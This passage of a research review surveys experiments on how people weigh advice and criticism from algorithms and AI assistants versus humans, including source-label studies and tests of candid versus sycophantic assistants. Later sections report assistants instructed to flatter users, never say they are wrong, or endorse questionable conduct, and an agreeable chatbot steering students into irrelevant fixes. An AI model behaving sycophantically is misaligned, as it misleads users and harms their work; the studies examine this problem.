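Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some were told that this was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were accurate. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when predicting the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. A group of 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in decision-making, predicted on average that people would trust the algorithm less in the attraction task.

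People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The right weight is about 0.5 for one person and close to 1 for an average of 314 people, so participants fell short by about 0.26 with the person and about 0.66 with the algorithm. Comparing the weights people give to human and machine advice doesn't show whether either weight is high enough.

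These results can be reconciled with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes, and people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or had no clear preference. Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the task about airline passengers with 403 people, none of whom saw any past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in oneself, and an author deciding whether to accept criticism is always weighing it against their own judgement.

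Expertise can make people less receptive to advice of any kind. In another experiment, 70 professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public made forecasts about world events and business. The professionals gave less weight than the public did to advice from both people and algorithms. Experts often have good reason to trust their own views, but these professionals used so little of the algorithm's advice that their forecasts ended up less accurate than the public's.

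The type of task also matters. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, most of whom only saw online advertisements. About 2.1% of people clicked on an advertisement for dating advice from a human, compared with 0.5% for dating advice from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. The researchers attribute the larger gap for dating advice to a belief that machines handle facts well but lack intuition and emotion. Clicks measure curiosity about advice rather than willingness to follow it, and advertising platforms choose who sees each advertisement, so the audiences may have differed.

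People's views of what a task requires can also change. In another of these experiments, participants predicting a stock index with an algorithm's help relied on it less if they had read that feelings drive share prices than if they had read that numerical indicators do. This difference disappeared when participants learned beforehand that algorithms could compose music and recognise emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) similarly reports that more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it said that data is the best guide to choosing a partner.

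In the experiment on attraction, people gave the algorithm more weight on a question about romance, which seems to contradict Castelo and colleagues. But they were estimating a stranger's reaction on a scale from 1 to 100, which may have felt more like a calculation than finding their own partner would. If so, people might accept an assistant's criticism of the statistics in an essay but dismiss its view that the opening is dull.

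Information about accuracy can outweigh all this. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported that patients preferred human doctors to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead's *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) reanalysed the data and found that patients preferred the doctor only when the two had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI performed better, they preferred it. This is hard to reconcile with the people who watched a model beat them and still avoided it. The explanation may be that a summary of past performance hides individual mistakes, whereas people who watch a model work see every one. Users of AI assistants are mostly in the second situation, because they rarely know how often an assistant's criticisms are right but remember some bad ones.

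### Being seen to follow the AI

Most of this research predates current AI systems, and participants usually made their choices in private. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator can see how often someone defers to an AI. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs, to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, workers picked one of 16 categories and then saw an AI's answer. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's.

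The workers knew that a human-resources specialist would help decide who got a second job at twice the pay. The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist's task was to judge how accurate they would be if they repeated the job with the same AI.

Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when only their accuracy was visible and in 26.2% when their switching was visible too. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Per 100 images, that is about four fewer switches and nearly three fewer correct answers, so most of the extra advice they turned down would have helped them. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Even the workers whose switching was hidden used the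 AI too little. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and always adopting its answer would have beaten the average in both groups.

Almog also let workers choose which quality to emphasise in the public feedback on their profile. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI. Workers seem to have feared that deferring to the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had good track records, and telling the workers so, didn't help.

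Their fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the raters' pay depended on their partner's accuracy and not on how the partner achieved it.

People may lose the face-saving advantage of using an assistant if a manager or colleague can see how often they accept its advice, as is often possible when it comments in a shared document. But the AI in this experiment classified images rather than criticising people's work, and the workers had spent only seconds on the answers they changed. Writers have more invested in their work, which could make them more reluctant to give way in public. But they can also explain in writing why they accepted a point, which may make them seem less lacking in confidence.

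### When the AI's advice is surprising

People's expectations also affect how they respond to AI. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments by Domenico di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo. When events matched their expectations, people tended to dismiss an AI suggestion that contradicted them, often assuming that the system was malfunctioning. When something unexpected had already happened, they tended to assume that the AI was right and that they had failed to understand it. If they couldn't find an explanation, they were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway.

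Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, use the term "problematization pivoting" for when people stop working on the original problem and try to work out what the AI could mean, ignoring other evidence they have. IESEG adds that people relied on the AI even more when its output was plainly absurd. This is worrying because AI systems are also more likely to be wrong in unusual cases. IESEG reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how often people behave like this.

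If criticism works the same way, the same person could make opposite mistakes within a week. A student who thinks an essay is nearly finished may assume the assistant has misread it and discount a valid objection. If a supervisor then unexpectedly rejects the draft, the student may accept almost anything the assistant suggests.

### Whether aversion extends to language models

The older findings may not carry over to AI assistants. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer, at 42%, described an equation or a calculation. An AI assistant, by contrast, can discuss an essay in fluent prose, give reasons, respond to objections and write poetry. In the stock-index experiment, just reading about such abilities reduced people's reluctance. But regular users have seen assistants make mistakes, and in the 2015 experiments, seeing mistakes was what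 put people off.

Recent evidence gives little sign that people are generally averse to advice from algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied whether they knew if the source was a human or an algorithm. They did not systematically favour the human answers. But the experiment leaves out what matters most for criticism, because an answer to someone else's question doesn't threaten anything the participants have made.

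The students who received GPT-4.1's suggestions on their own research proposals accepted most of the flawed ones when they didn't have to give a reason, which is hard to reconcile with a strong distrust of machines. But the proposals were short and written for a course, and the students had probably invested less in them than a researcher invests in a paper. Beginners may be more at risk of accepting too much from an assistant, and experts with finished work to defend, of accepting too little.

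## Experiments that change who the criticism seems to come from

People who reject an assistant's criticism may object to the criticism or to the assistant. Experiments can separate these two reasons by varying only the source label. With the bus-lane essay, for example, an AI could write the comments, and a coin toss could decide whether each student is told that a tutor or an AI wrote them. If students told that a tutor wrote them revise more on average, the label must be the reason.

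This design usually involves deception, since at least one group gets a false label, and it only works if people believe the label. To compare the criticism itself, researchers can instead give people feedback that actually comes from different sources, without revealing the source.

### Ratings and behaviour

Labels affect how people rate feedback. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, by Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain, Swamy and colleagues (2025), 472 students each received two sets of comments on their own writing, one from a teacher and one from an AI. According to Glessmer's blog post about the research, *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)*, students first rated both sets without knowing which was which, and most guessed that the teacher had written the better one. When they learned the sources, they raised their ratings of the teacher's comments and lowered their ratings of the AI's,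 which they now found less genuine. Tiredness on a second reading can't explain this, because it wouldn't move the two ratings in opposite directions. But the experiment measured only opinions, so students might still have made equal use of both sets.

An older experiment suggests that people might act on criticism from AI assistants. In 2008, Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith gave college students detailed feedback on their essays and attributed it to either an instructor or a computer. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) reports that the essays improved under both labels, but that students rated the same feedback as more accurate when it seemed to come from an instructor.

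Morris and Maes then tested whether the label changes how people work. They recruited 148 people with little or no programming experience for an hour-long tutorial on making pictures with code. At four points, participants submitted their code and received comments. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments from the same instructions. One group saw an AI label and got the comments after 5 seconds. Another saw the same label but waited 60 seconds. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but the researchers told them that a human teaching assistant was reviewing their code.

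The second group is there because human feedback normally takes longer to arrive, so comparing it with instant AI feedback would mix up the effect of the label with the effect of the wait. The 25-person pilot had this problem. In one part of the tutorial, participants worked for 18.9 minutes when the feedback was labeled as human and 7.0 minutes when it was labeled as AI, but those in the human-label group also waited about two minutes for their feedback.

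In the larger experiment, Morris and Maes found that people who believed the human label spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds for people who waited equally long for comments with an AI label. The difference is 0.61 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.013. This does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set in advance because they were looking at five kinds of behaviour. The believers' code was not significantly longer or more complex, and they did not rate the comments as significantly more helpful.

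Among people who saw the AI label, those who waited a minute for comments wrote more complex code than those who got them instantly. The difference was 0.55 standard deviations and met the stricter threshold. Morris and Maes suggest that the pause gave people time to reflect.

Of the 50 people who saw the human label, 23 (46%) said afterwards that they hadn't believed it. Compared with people who had waited equally long for openly AI feedback, these 23 spent less time on the task, by 0.70 standard deviations, and wrote less complex code, by 0.77. About 26% of them admitted to skimming the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes think people who realize a label is false feel deceived and lose interest.

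That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to believe or disbelieve. Believers and disbelievers had similar experience and attitudes beforehand, but groups of 27 and 23 are too small to rule out important differences. People who were already bored may also have been more likely to say the assistant seemed fake.

The same problem affects the main result, which leaves out the disbelievers. A fairer test of the label includes everyone who saw it. Weighting the two subgroups by size gives a rough difference in time on task of

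0.54 × 0.61 − 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.01 standard deviations.

On average, the human label made almost no difference to how long people worked. By the same calculation, the group with the human label was about 0.2 standard deviations behind on code complexity. Believing that a person has read their work may well motivate people, but claiming that a person had read it did not help in this experiment.

### Criticism from a manager or from an AI

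Researchers have found larger differences at work, though often by asking people to imagine a situation. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine a performance review. It praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. Everyone read the same review, but the researchers gave four different accounts of how the manager had produced it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they intended to correct the mistake:

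| How the manager produced the review | Intention to correct the mistake |
|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 |
| Reviewed and approved an AI's text | 5.18 |
| Sent an AI's text unchanged | 4.43 |

Only the unchanged AI text did significantly worse than the manager's own. People who were generally anxious about AI did not react very differently from others, so the gap doesn't seem to come from fear of the technology. It may have more to do with the manager, who skips part of the job by forwarding an AI's review without editing it. Employees could resent that however good the review is. In line with this, the largest drop was in employees' willingness to take professional questions to the manager, from 5.31 to 3.43.

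Marót and colleagues also warn that reactions may be weaker outside the experiment, because the descriptions drew so much attention to the source. Even so, only 64% of participants could say afterwards which of the four descriptions they had read. The differences were larger among those who could.

Other researchers have asked what people feel when the criticism is harsher. In *Shame or Anger?* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 265 Chinese employees read about either a leader or an AI system criticising Chen Yu, a fictional worker who had fallen short at work, and rated how ashamed and angry Chen Yu would feel. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 772 people in total, which measured shame and confidence but not anger. In the first two, participants imagined ranking in the bottom 30% of their department.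 In the third, they did a real task, listing ideas for a workplace coffee area, and then received a made-up ranking in the bottom 30%. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 5, with the leader's criticism first and the AI's second.

| Experiment | Shame | Anger | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, imagined co-worker | 3.57 / 2.88 | 2.05 / 2.25 | not measured |
| Li and colleagues, imagined, China | 3.59 / 3.34 | not measured | 2.61 / 2.37 |
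| Li and colleagues, imagined, United States | 3.47 / 3.05 | not measured | 3.45 / 2.63 |
| Li and colleagues, real task, China | 3.04 / 2.67 | not measured | 2.83 / 2.46 |

A leader's criticism caused more shame than an AI's in all four experiments, which fits the idea that people lose less face in front of a machine. The evidence on anger is much weaker because it comes from guesses about a fictional person, and both averages are low. The paper reports similar effect sizes for shame (0.78 standard deviations) and anger (0.76), but these appear to be the standard deviations themselves, printed by mistake. The reported averages imply differences of about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger.

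Liao and colleagues also surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Employees who reported more criticism from an AI also reported more anger, and angrier employees said they did more to avoid demanding work. Employees who reported more criticism from a leader also reported more shame, and those who reported more shame said they did more to build their skills and take on new projects. These are all correlations between self-reports, and those between the emotions and the matching behaviour (0.86 and 0.88) are so high that the questions may partly have measured the same thing.

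Li and colleagues found the opposite association for shame, which went with wanting to withdraw, for example by thinking about being absent. Low confidence also went with wanting to withdraw. A leader's criticism caused more shame, but an AI's lowered confidence more, so the two effects on withdrawal nearly cancelled out. In the American experiment, criticism from an AI rather than a leader reduced withdrawal by 0.10 points through less shame and increased it by 0.12 points through lower confidence. So even if AI criticism reliably causes less shame, people won't necessarily respond to it better.

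The third experiment suggests why an AI's criticism might hurt people's confidence. Before the coffee-area task, Li and colleagues gave everyone a quiz about AI and randomly told them they had beaten either 90% or 10% of other people. Those who thought they knew a lot about AI were less confident after its criticism than after a leader's (2.40 compared with 3.07), but felt about as much shame after either. Those who thought they knew little felt more shame after a leader's criticism, but were about equally confident after either. People may find it easier to shrug off an AI's criticism if they don't think much of AI. If so, this advantage could shrink as assistants gain respect.

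### Effort under AI evaluation

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, measured behavior rather than feelings. They asked 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food bank and timed the writing without telling them. The researchers truthfully told some volunteers that people would judge the messages, and others that an AI would. Separately, some could earn bonuses for good messages.

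Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those who expected an AI judge wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less, a drop of 12% to 14%. Expecting an AI judge made no detectable difference to how long the volunteers who cared more spent writing. Nobody had received any criticism yet, so this drop was a response to the prospect of AI evaluation. Volunteers thought the AI would be worse at recognising good messages, and this belief statistically accounted for about a quarter of the lost effort. Some learned that the AI would judge how sympathetic and relatable their messages were. They believed this, but it didn't change how effective they thought the AI was or how hard they worked.

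A week later, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and could write campaign slogans without pay. Among unpaid volunteers with below-median messages, those with an AI judge spent about 13 seconds (20%) less on the slogans than those with human judges. Abel and colleagues treat this difference as statistically significant, but a nearly identical estimate elsewhere in their paper, 12.6 seconds with a standard error of 7.65, just misses the lenient 10% threshold. The feedback also gave volunteers nothing specific to fix. The result is weak evidence that AI criticism discourages people, and it doesn't show whether they would act on a comment about a particular fault.

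### Better feedback and the cost of disclosing its source

The label and the content of feedback can have opposite effects. The clearest demonstration is *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which predates the current AI assistants. It studied 265 new employees of a financial services company who phoned customers about overdue payments. An AI system transcribed their calls, found mistakes such as vague information or insults, and recommended better wording from the company's records. Human managers did the same job by listening to calls. The AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee per day, and employees received the results by email.

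The company randomly assigned whether an AI or a manager produced each employee's feedback and, independently, which of the two the email credited. Some employees therefore received an AI's feedback labeled as a manager's, and others received a manager's feedback labeled as an AI's. The table shows the average amount employees collected per day over the following month, in local currency.

| Real source | AI label | Manager label |
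|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received the managers'. The AI found about twice as many mistakes and recommended more corrections for each one. Employees who saw an AI label collected 5.4% less than those who saw a manager label, regardless of which had produced the feedback. If a company openly replaced its managers' feedback with the AI's, collections would rise 6.9%, from 10,489 to 11,212. They would rise 13.3% if the company credited the AI's feedback to managers, so disclosing the source would remove about half of the gain.

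Tong and colleagues also counted the mistakes from the first week that no longer appeared in the fourth. Among employees who received the AI's feedback, those told it came from an AI corrected an average of 14.1 mistakes, 23% fewer than the 18.4 corrected by those told that equivalent feedback came from a manager. This count is the closest any of these workplace studies comes to measuring whether people act on feedback.

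In a survey afterwards, employees who saw the AI label trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. Their worry is understandable, since a system that could assess phone calls might seem like a step towards one that could make them. The label had a harmful effect on employees in their first few months, but Tong and colleagues found no clear effect on those who had been there for at least four months, perhaps because they felt more secure.

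None of these employees had received feedback from an AI before, and the system did a narrow job with an error rate below 1% in testing. The 5.4% loss may therefore be weak evidence about people who use assistants every day, choose when to ask for criticism and have seen it go wrong. But the experiment shows that people can benefit from AI criticism while using it less than they would if it came from a manager.

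### When AI criticism does better

Two sets of experiments found an advantage for feedback labelled as coming from an AI. In *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (2026), 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI feedback on an essay and were told that it came from either an AI or an experienced teacher. Learners rated the feedback slightly higher on all seven measures when they thought a teacher had written it, though the differences could be due to chance. Those told it came from an AI made significantly more revisions, especially text replacements. The researchers suggest that these learners worried less about being judged and felt freer to experiment, but they may also have copied the suggestions without much thought.

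Turel (2025), in *To learn or not learn from AI?*, ran four experiments with 1,766 people in total. Participants remembered new insights better after negative feedback from an AI than from a human, but the source made no difference when the feedback was positive. People tend to forget criticism that threatens their self-image, and Turel found that they do this with an AI's criticism too. AI criticism also made participants angry and lowered their self-esteem, and these reactions statistically accounted for part of the effect on memory. People who are angry at AI criticism therefore don't always ignore it. Remembering a point is only the first step towards using it, though, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone's work improved.

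Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, hid who wrote the feedback instead of changing who it seemed to come from. Ninety students at the University of Zurich wrote a graded assignment about evaluating a school and could revise it after receiving feedback. They knew the feedback would come from a teacher, another student or a version of GPT-4 with access to the course materials, but not which. All the feedback followed the same template and arrived after seven days, so students could not identify the source from the format or the delay.

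Students rated the AI's feedback as fairer than the teachers', at 8.5 compared with 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They also found the teachers' feedback the hardest to accept, but this difference was statistically significant only in comparison with feedback from other students. Students who got the teachers' feedback nevertheless improved more in two respects. Graders gave them 3.04 out of 4 for their revised arguments, compared with 2.59 for students who got the AI's feedback, and 4.64 out of 6 for formal matters such as referencing, compared with 4.17. Scores for the accuracy and coverage of the content did not differ significantly.

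Students didn't know whether a teacher or an AI had written the criticism, so they must have been reacting to the text. The teachers' criticism may have been harder to take because it was blunter or asked for more difficult changes. The result also came from one course and one version of GPT-4, and newer models might help students more. Still, it shows that people can dislike the feedback that improves their work the most, which is a reason to be careful with all the ratings above.

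### Testing explanations for the disagreement

The trial by Weidlich and colleagues used no labels, so it doesn't really conflict with the label experiments. It is harder to explain why an AI label led employees to correct fewer mistakes and volunteers to write for less time, but led language learners to revise more and Turel's participants to remember more.

All four of these results concern what people did or remembered, so measuring ratings in some experiments and behaviour in others can't be the whole explanation. The use of imagined scenarios can't be either. When Li and colleagues used a real task, the gap in shame was 0.37 points, within the range of 0.25 to 0.42 in their imagined scenarios. The employees who corrected fewer mistakes were also doing their real jobs.

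People might put less general effort into work that only a machine will see, but take in a specific criticism more easily when it comes from a machine. This would fit most of the results. The volunteers who wrote for less time were producing new work for an AI to judge, and the coders who believed their assistant was human spent longer on the tutorial. The language learners and Turel's participants were responding to particular comments. The call-centre employees are an exception, because they were also responding to particular comments, but the AI label made them correct fewer mistakes.

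The difference may be that those employees felt threatened by the AI. An AI label can spare people the embarrassment of looking incompetent in front of someone, but it can also make them fear being replaced or assessed unfairly. At the call centre, employees who saw the AI label were more worried about losing their jobs, and the label had no clear effect on those who had worked there longer. A learner revising an essay has much less to fear from an AI. The experiment by Abel and colleagues partly tests this explanation, because only some of the volunteers had money at stake. Among those who cared less about the cause, an AI judge reduced writing time by 40 seconds with bonuses and 36 without, so financial stakes made little difference. But losing a bonus of at most $11 is much less serious than losing a job, and none of these experiments randomly varied whether the AI could threaten someone's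 position.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. If the 52 language learners were split evenly, the difference between the two groups' averages would have to be about 0.56 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A study this small can detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it. Turel's four experiments are much larger, but they measured memory.

Whether people believe a label also depends on when they see it. Hardly anyone in 2008 would have suspected that a computer wrote an instructor's detailed comments. By 2026, almost half of the people who saw a human label in Morris and Maes' experiment didn't believe it. Teachers and managers who send AI-written criticism under their own names risk the same suspicion, and their students and employees may lose the motivation that real human attention provides.

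If threat is the main explanation, authors who privately ask an assistant to criticise a draft should benefit almost as much when they know the critic is an AI. The language learners were closest to that situation, and they revised more.

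## Experiments that make an assistant more or less candid

Even when authors know their critic is an AI, the criticism they get depends on how candid it is. Developers can adjust this through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Researchers can therefore run experiments in which everyone works with an AI, but some people are assigned one that points out their mistakes and others one that goes along with them.

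### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective version had instructions to correct users directly, hold its position unless they offered new evidence or a good reason, and skip unnecessary praise. The soft-sycophantic version had to agree first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic version had instructions never to tell users they were wrong, even when they were.

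The instructions worked. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to factual questions, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic version and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one. Without pressure, all four were about equally accurate on a separate test of general knowledge.

Another test was closer to criticism of people's work. Each version gave feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without the user saying they really liked the piece. If this remark had no effect, feedback would be more positive with it about half the time. Excluding ties, feedback with the remark was more positive in 94.7% of comparisons for the baseline and 65.2% for the objective version. Both versions therefore tended to shift their feedback towards what the user seemed to want, but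 the baseline did so much more consistently.

In the first of two experiments with real users, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version 3.66 on average for treating their viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. The objective version also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26).

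Neither sycophantic version did detectably better than the baseline on any of these ratings. The baseline was already quite sycophantic, so making an assistant more agreeable may do little to improve its ratings.

Participants shifted their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between the objective version and the baseline. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but the evidence for this difference was weaker after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

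All of these ratings come from conversations about policy, in which participants had produced no work for the assistant to criticise. The second experiment did involve criticism of people's work. A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, asked their assigned version for feedback at least twice, and made the revisions themselves, because none of the versions was allowed to rewrite the email for them. Naveed and Fain report no ratings of the assistant from this experiment, so it doesn't show whether people disliked candid criticism of their writing. It does show what they did with it:

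| Version | Average words added | Average gain in quality (0–5 scale) | Final quality compared with baseline, adjusted for the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | 0.337 | +0.027 |
| Baseline | 8.88 | 0.285 | – |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.69 | 0.316 | +0.042 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.78 | 0.239 | +0.036 |

People added the most words after feedback from the objective version, but the only significant difference Naveed and Fain report is about eight words, between the objective and soft-sycophantic versions. A broader measure of how much the text changed showed no reliable differences. The extra words may have supplied missing details, such as the date the headphones arrived, or they may have been padding.

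Final quality did not differ detectably between versions, but the experiment couldn't rule out a useful difference. The 95% confidence interval for the objective version's effect on final quality relative to the baseline was −0.13 to +0.18 points. People who used the baseline improved their emails by 0.285 points on average, so the data are compatible with candour increasing that improvement by more than half or reducing it by more than a third.

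The task also left a candid assistant little to criticize. About 64% of participants described their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones contains no argument that could be wrong. Another AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the drafts using the scoring guide for an English test for non-native speakers, which mostly covers grammar, vocabulary, politeness and supporting detail. Grading was blind to which version each person had used, but Naveed and Fain didn't check the scores against those of human graders.

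The biggest problem in interpreting the ratings is that the system prompts varied tone along with candour. The objective version was instructed to be brief and the sycophantic versions to be warm, so participants may have disliked the disagreement, the way the assistant expressed it, or both, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge.

### When agreement misleads people

Candour should matter more when a mistaken belief stops people from improving their work. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two programs to repair. Each program trained a machine-learning model to make predictions and contained four planted errors. The students knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts. They wrote down what they thought was wrong with each program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with a chatbot's help.

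Each student used a corrective chatbot for one program and an agreeable one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received a summary of the student's apparent misconceptions, but only the agreeable chatbot was told to be sycophantic. With the corrective chatbot, students made, on average, 49% of the improvement that fixing every error would have produced. With the agreeable one they made 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

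The students asked both chatbots a similar number of questions based on a misconception and relied on their advice about equally often, but the advice differed. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about an imagined problem and received code to fix it. The student then spent several exchanges trying to get the irrelevant code to run, and later told the researchers, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

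Students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Only 7 of the 24 noticed a difference related to agreeableness. Some of the others thought they had asked the agreeable chatbot worse questions, so they had no reason to rate it lower for a poor result.

Candour didn't always help. One student was sure that a model wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't apply to new cases) because it used only six features. The corrective chatbot correctly told the student that the model was overfitting, but the student discounted the criticism and didn't fix the model. The student later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still believing that it had been wrong.

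The ratings were similar, but Bo and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller penalty for candour. The corrective chatbot was also unusually well informed, because its summary of the student's misconceptions came from a model that had seen the solutions. An ordinary assistant told to be more candid would sometimes correct people who were right.

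In pilot tests for the experiment, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students simply asked what was wrong with the code, because the students had revealed few beliefs for the agreeable one to endorse. This suggests that the graduate student with the bus-lane essay might get franker criticism by asking for the weakest point in the argument than by asking whether the assistant agrees that the argument is strong.

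### Certainty and trust

Larger experiments have tested how an AI's agreement affects people's judgement of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of conversation with an AI that either endorsed or condemned what they had done.

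Participants whose AI endorsed them rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses 0.46 points better and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

These differences don't measure the effect of ordinary candour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that they instructed the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. A candid assistant would sometimes have taken the user's side, and would often have found fault with both people. The experiments had no such middle condition, so people may have been reacting against blanket condemnation as much as enjoying the endorsement.

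Participants called the two AIs objective about equally often. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) suggests this may be because assistants seldom tell users outright that they are right. One user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. A model replied in measured, almost academic language that the behaviour seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Such a reply can read as analysis even though it excuses the user.

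Political conversations showed a different pattern in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which studied short chats about divisive topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people first stated their views on gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one had the opposite effect. People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased.

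If people react the same way, they may take accurate criticism of their work as a sign that the assistant is hostile to their position. This seems more likely for an essay that defends a political view than for a program that crashes.

Rathje and colleagues also found that the one-sided choice of facts in sycophantic responses accounted for the increase in extremity and certainty, while the validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. An assistant might therefore be able to offer some of the validation people enjoy without misleading them. For example, it could acknowledge the student's reasons for believing in bus lanes and still report that deaths fell just as fast elsewhere. But Kluger and DeNisi's results on praise suggest that such validation could backfire if it shifted the student's attention from the essay to themselves.

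### Lower ratings without any criticism

People can also give a lower rating to an assistant that hasn't criticised them at all. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 American workers wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid working at a large company.

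For the first brief, about half of the participants used a more demanding version of the assistant. Before drafting, it asked them to specify their message, their readers and what they wanted those readers to do, and then to choose how to break the task into parts. The other participants used the ordinary version, which they could prompt however they liked. Both groups used the ordinary version for the second brief.

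| | Demanding version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload, first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time spent on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental workload, second brief (1–10) | 4.1 | 3.9 |

An AI grader scored the first briefs of people who used the demanding version 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, or about 0.29 standard deviations. Their second briefs, written without the extra steps, still scored 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who read about a fifth of the briefs, agreed only moderately with the grader but also preferred this group's briefs. However, people who used the demanding version rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control.

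The most likely reason for the lower ratings is that the assistant made these people do more work, since nobody had told them that they were wrong or that their work was poor. Criticism also creates work, however kindly the assistant words it, so this could explain some of the lower ratings for candid assistants in other experiments. Developers train assistants partly on users' ratings, which could teach an assistant to avoid useful demands as well as unwelcome opinions.

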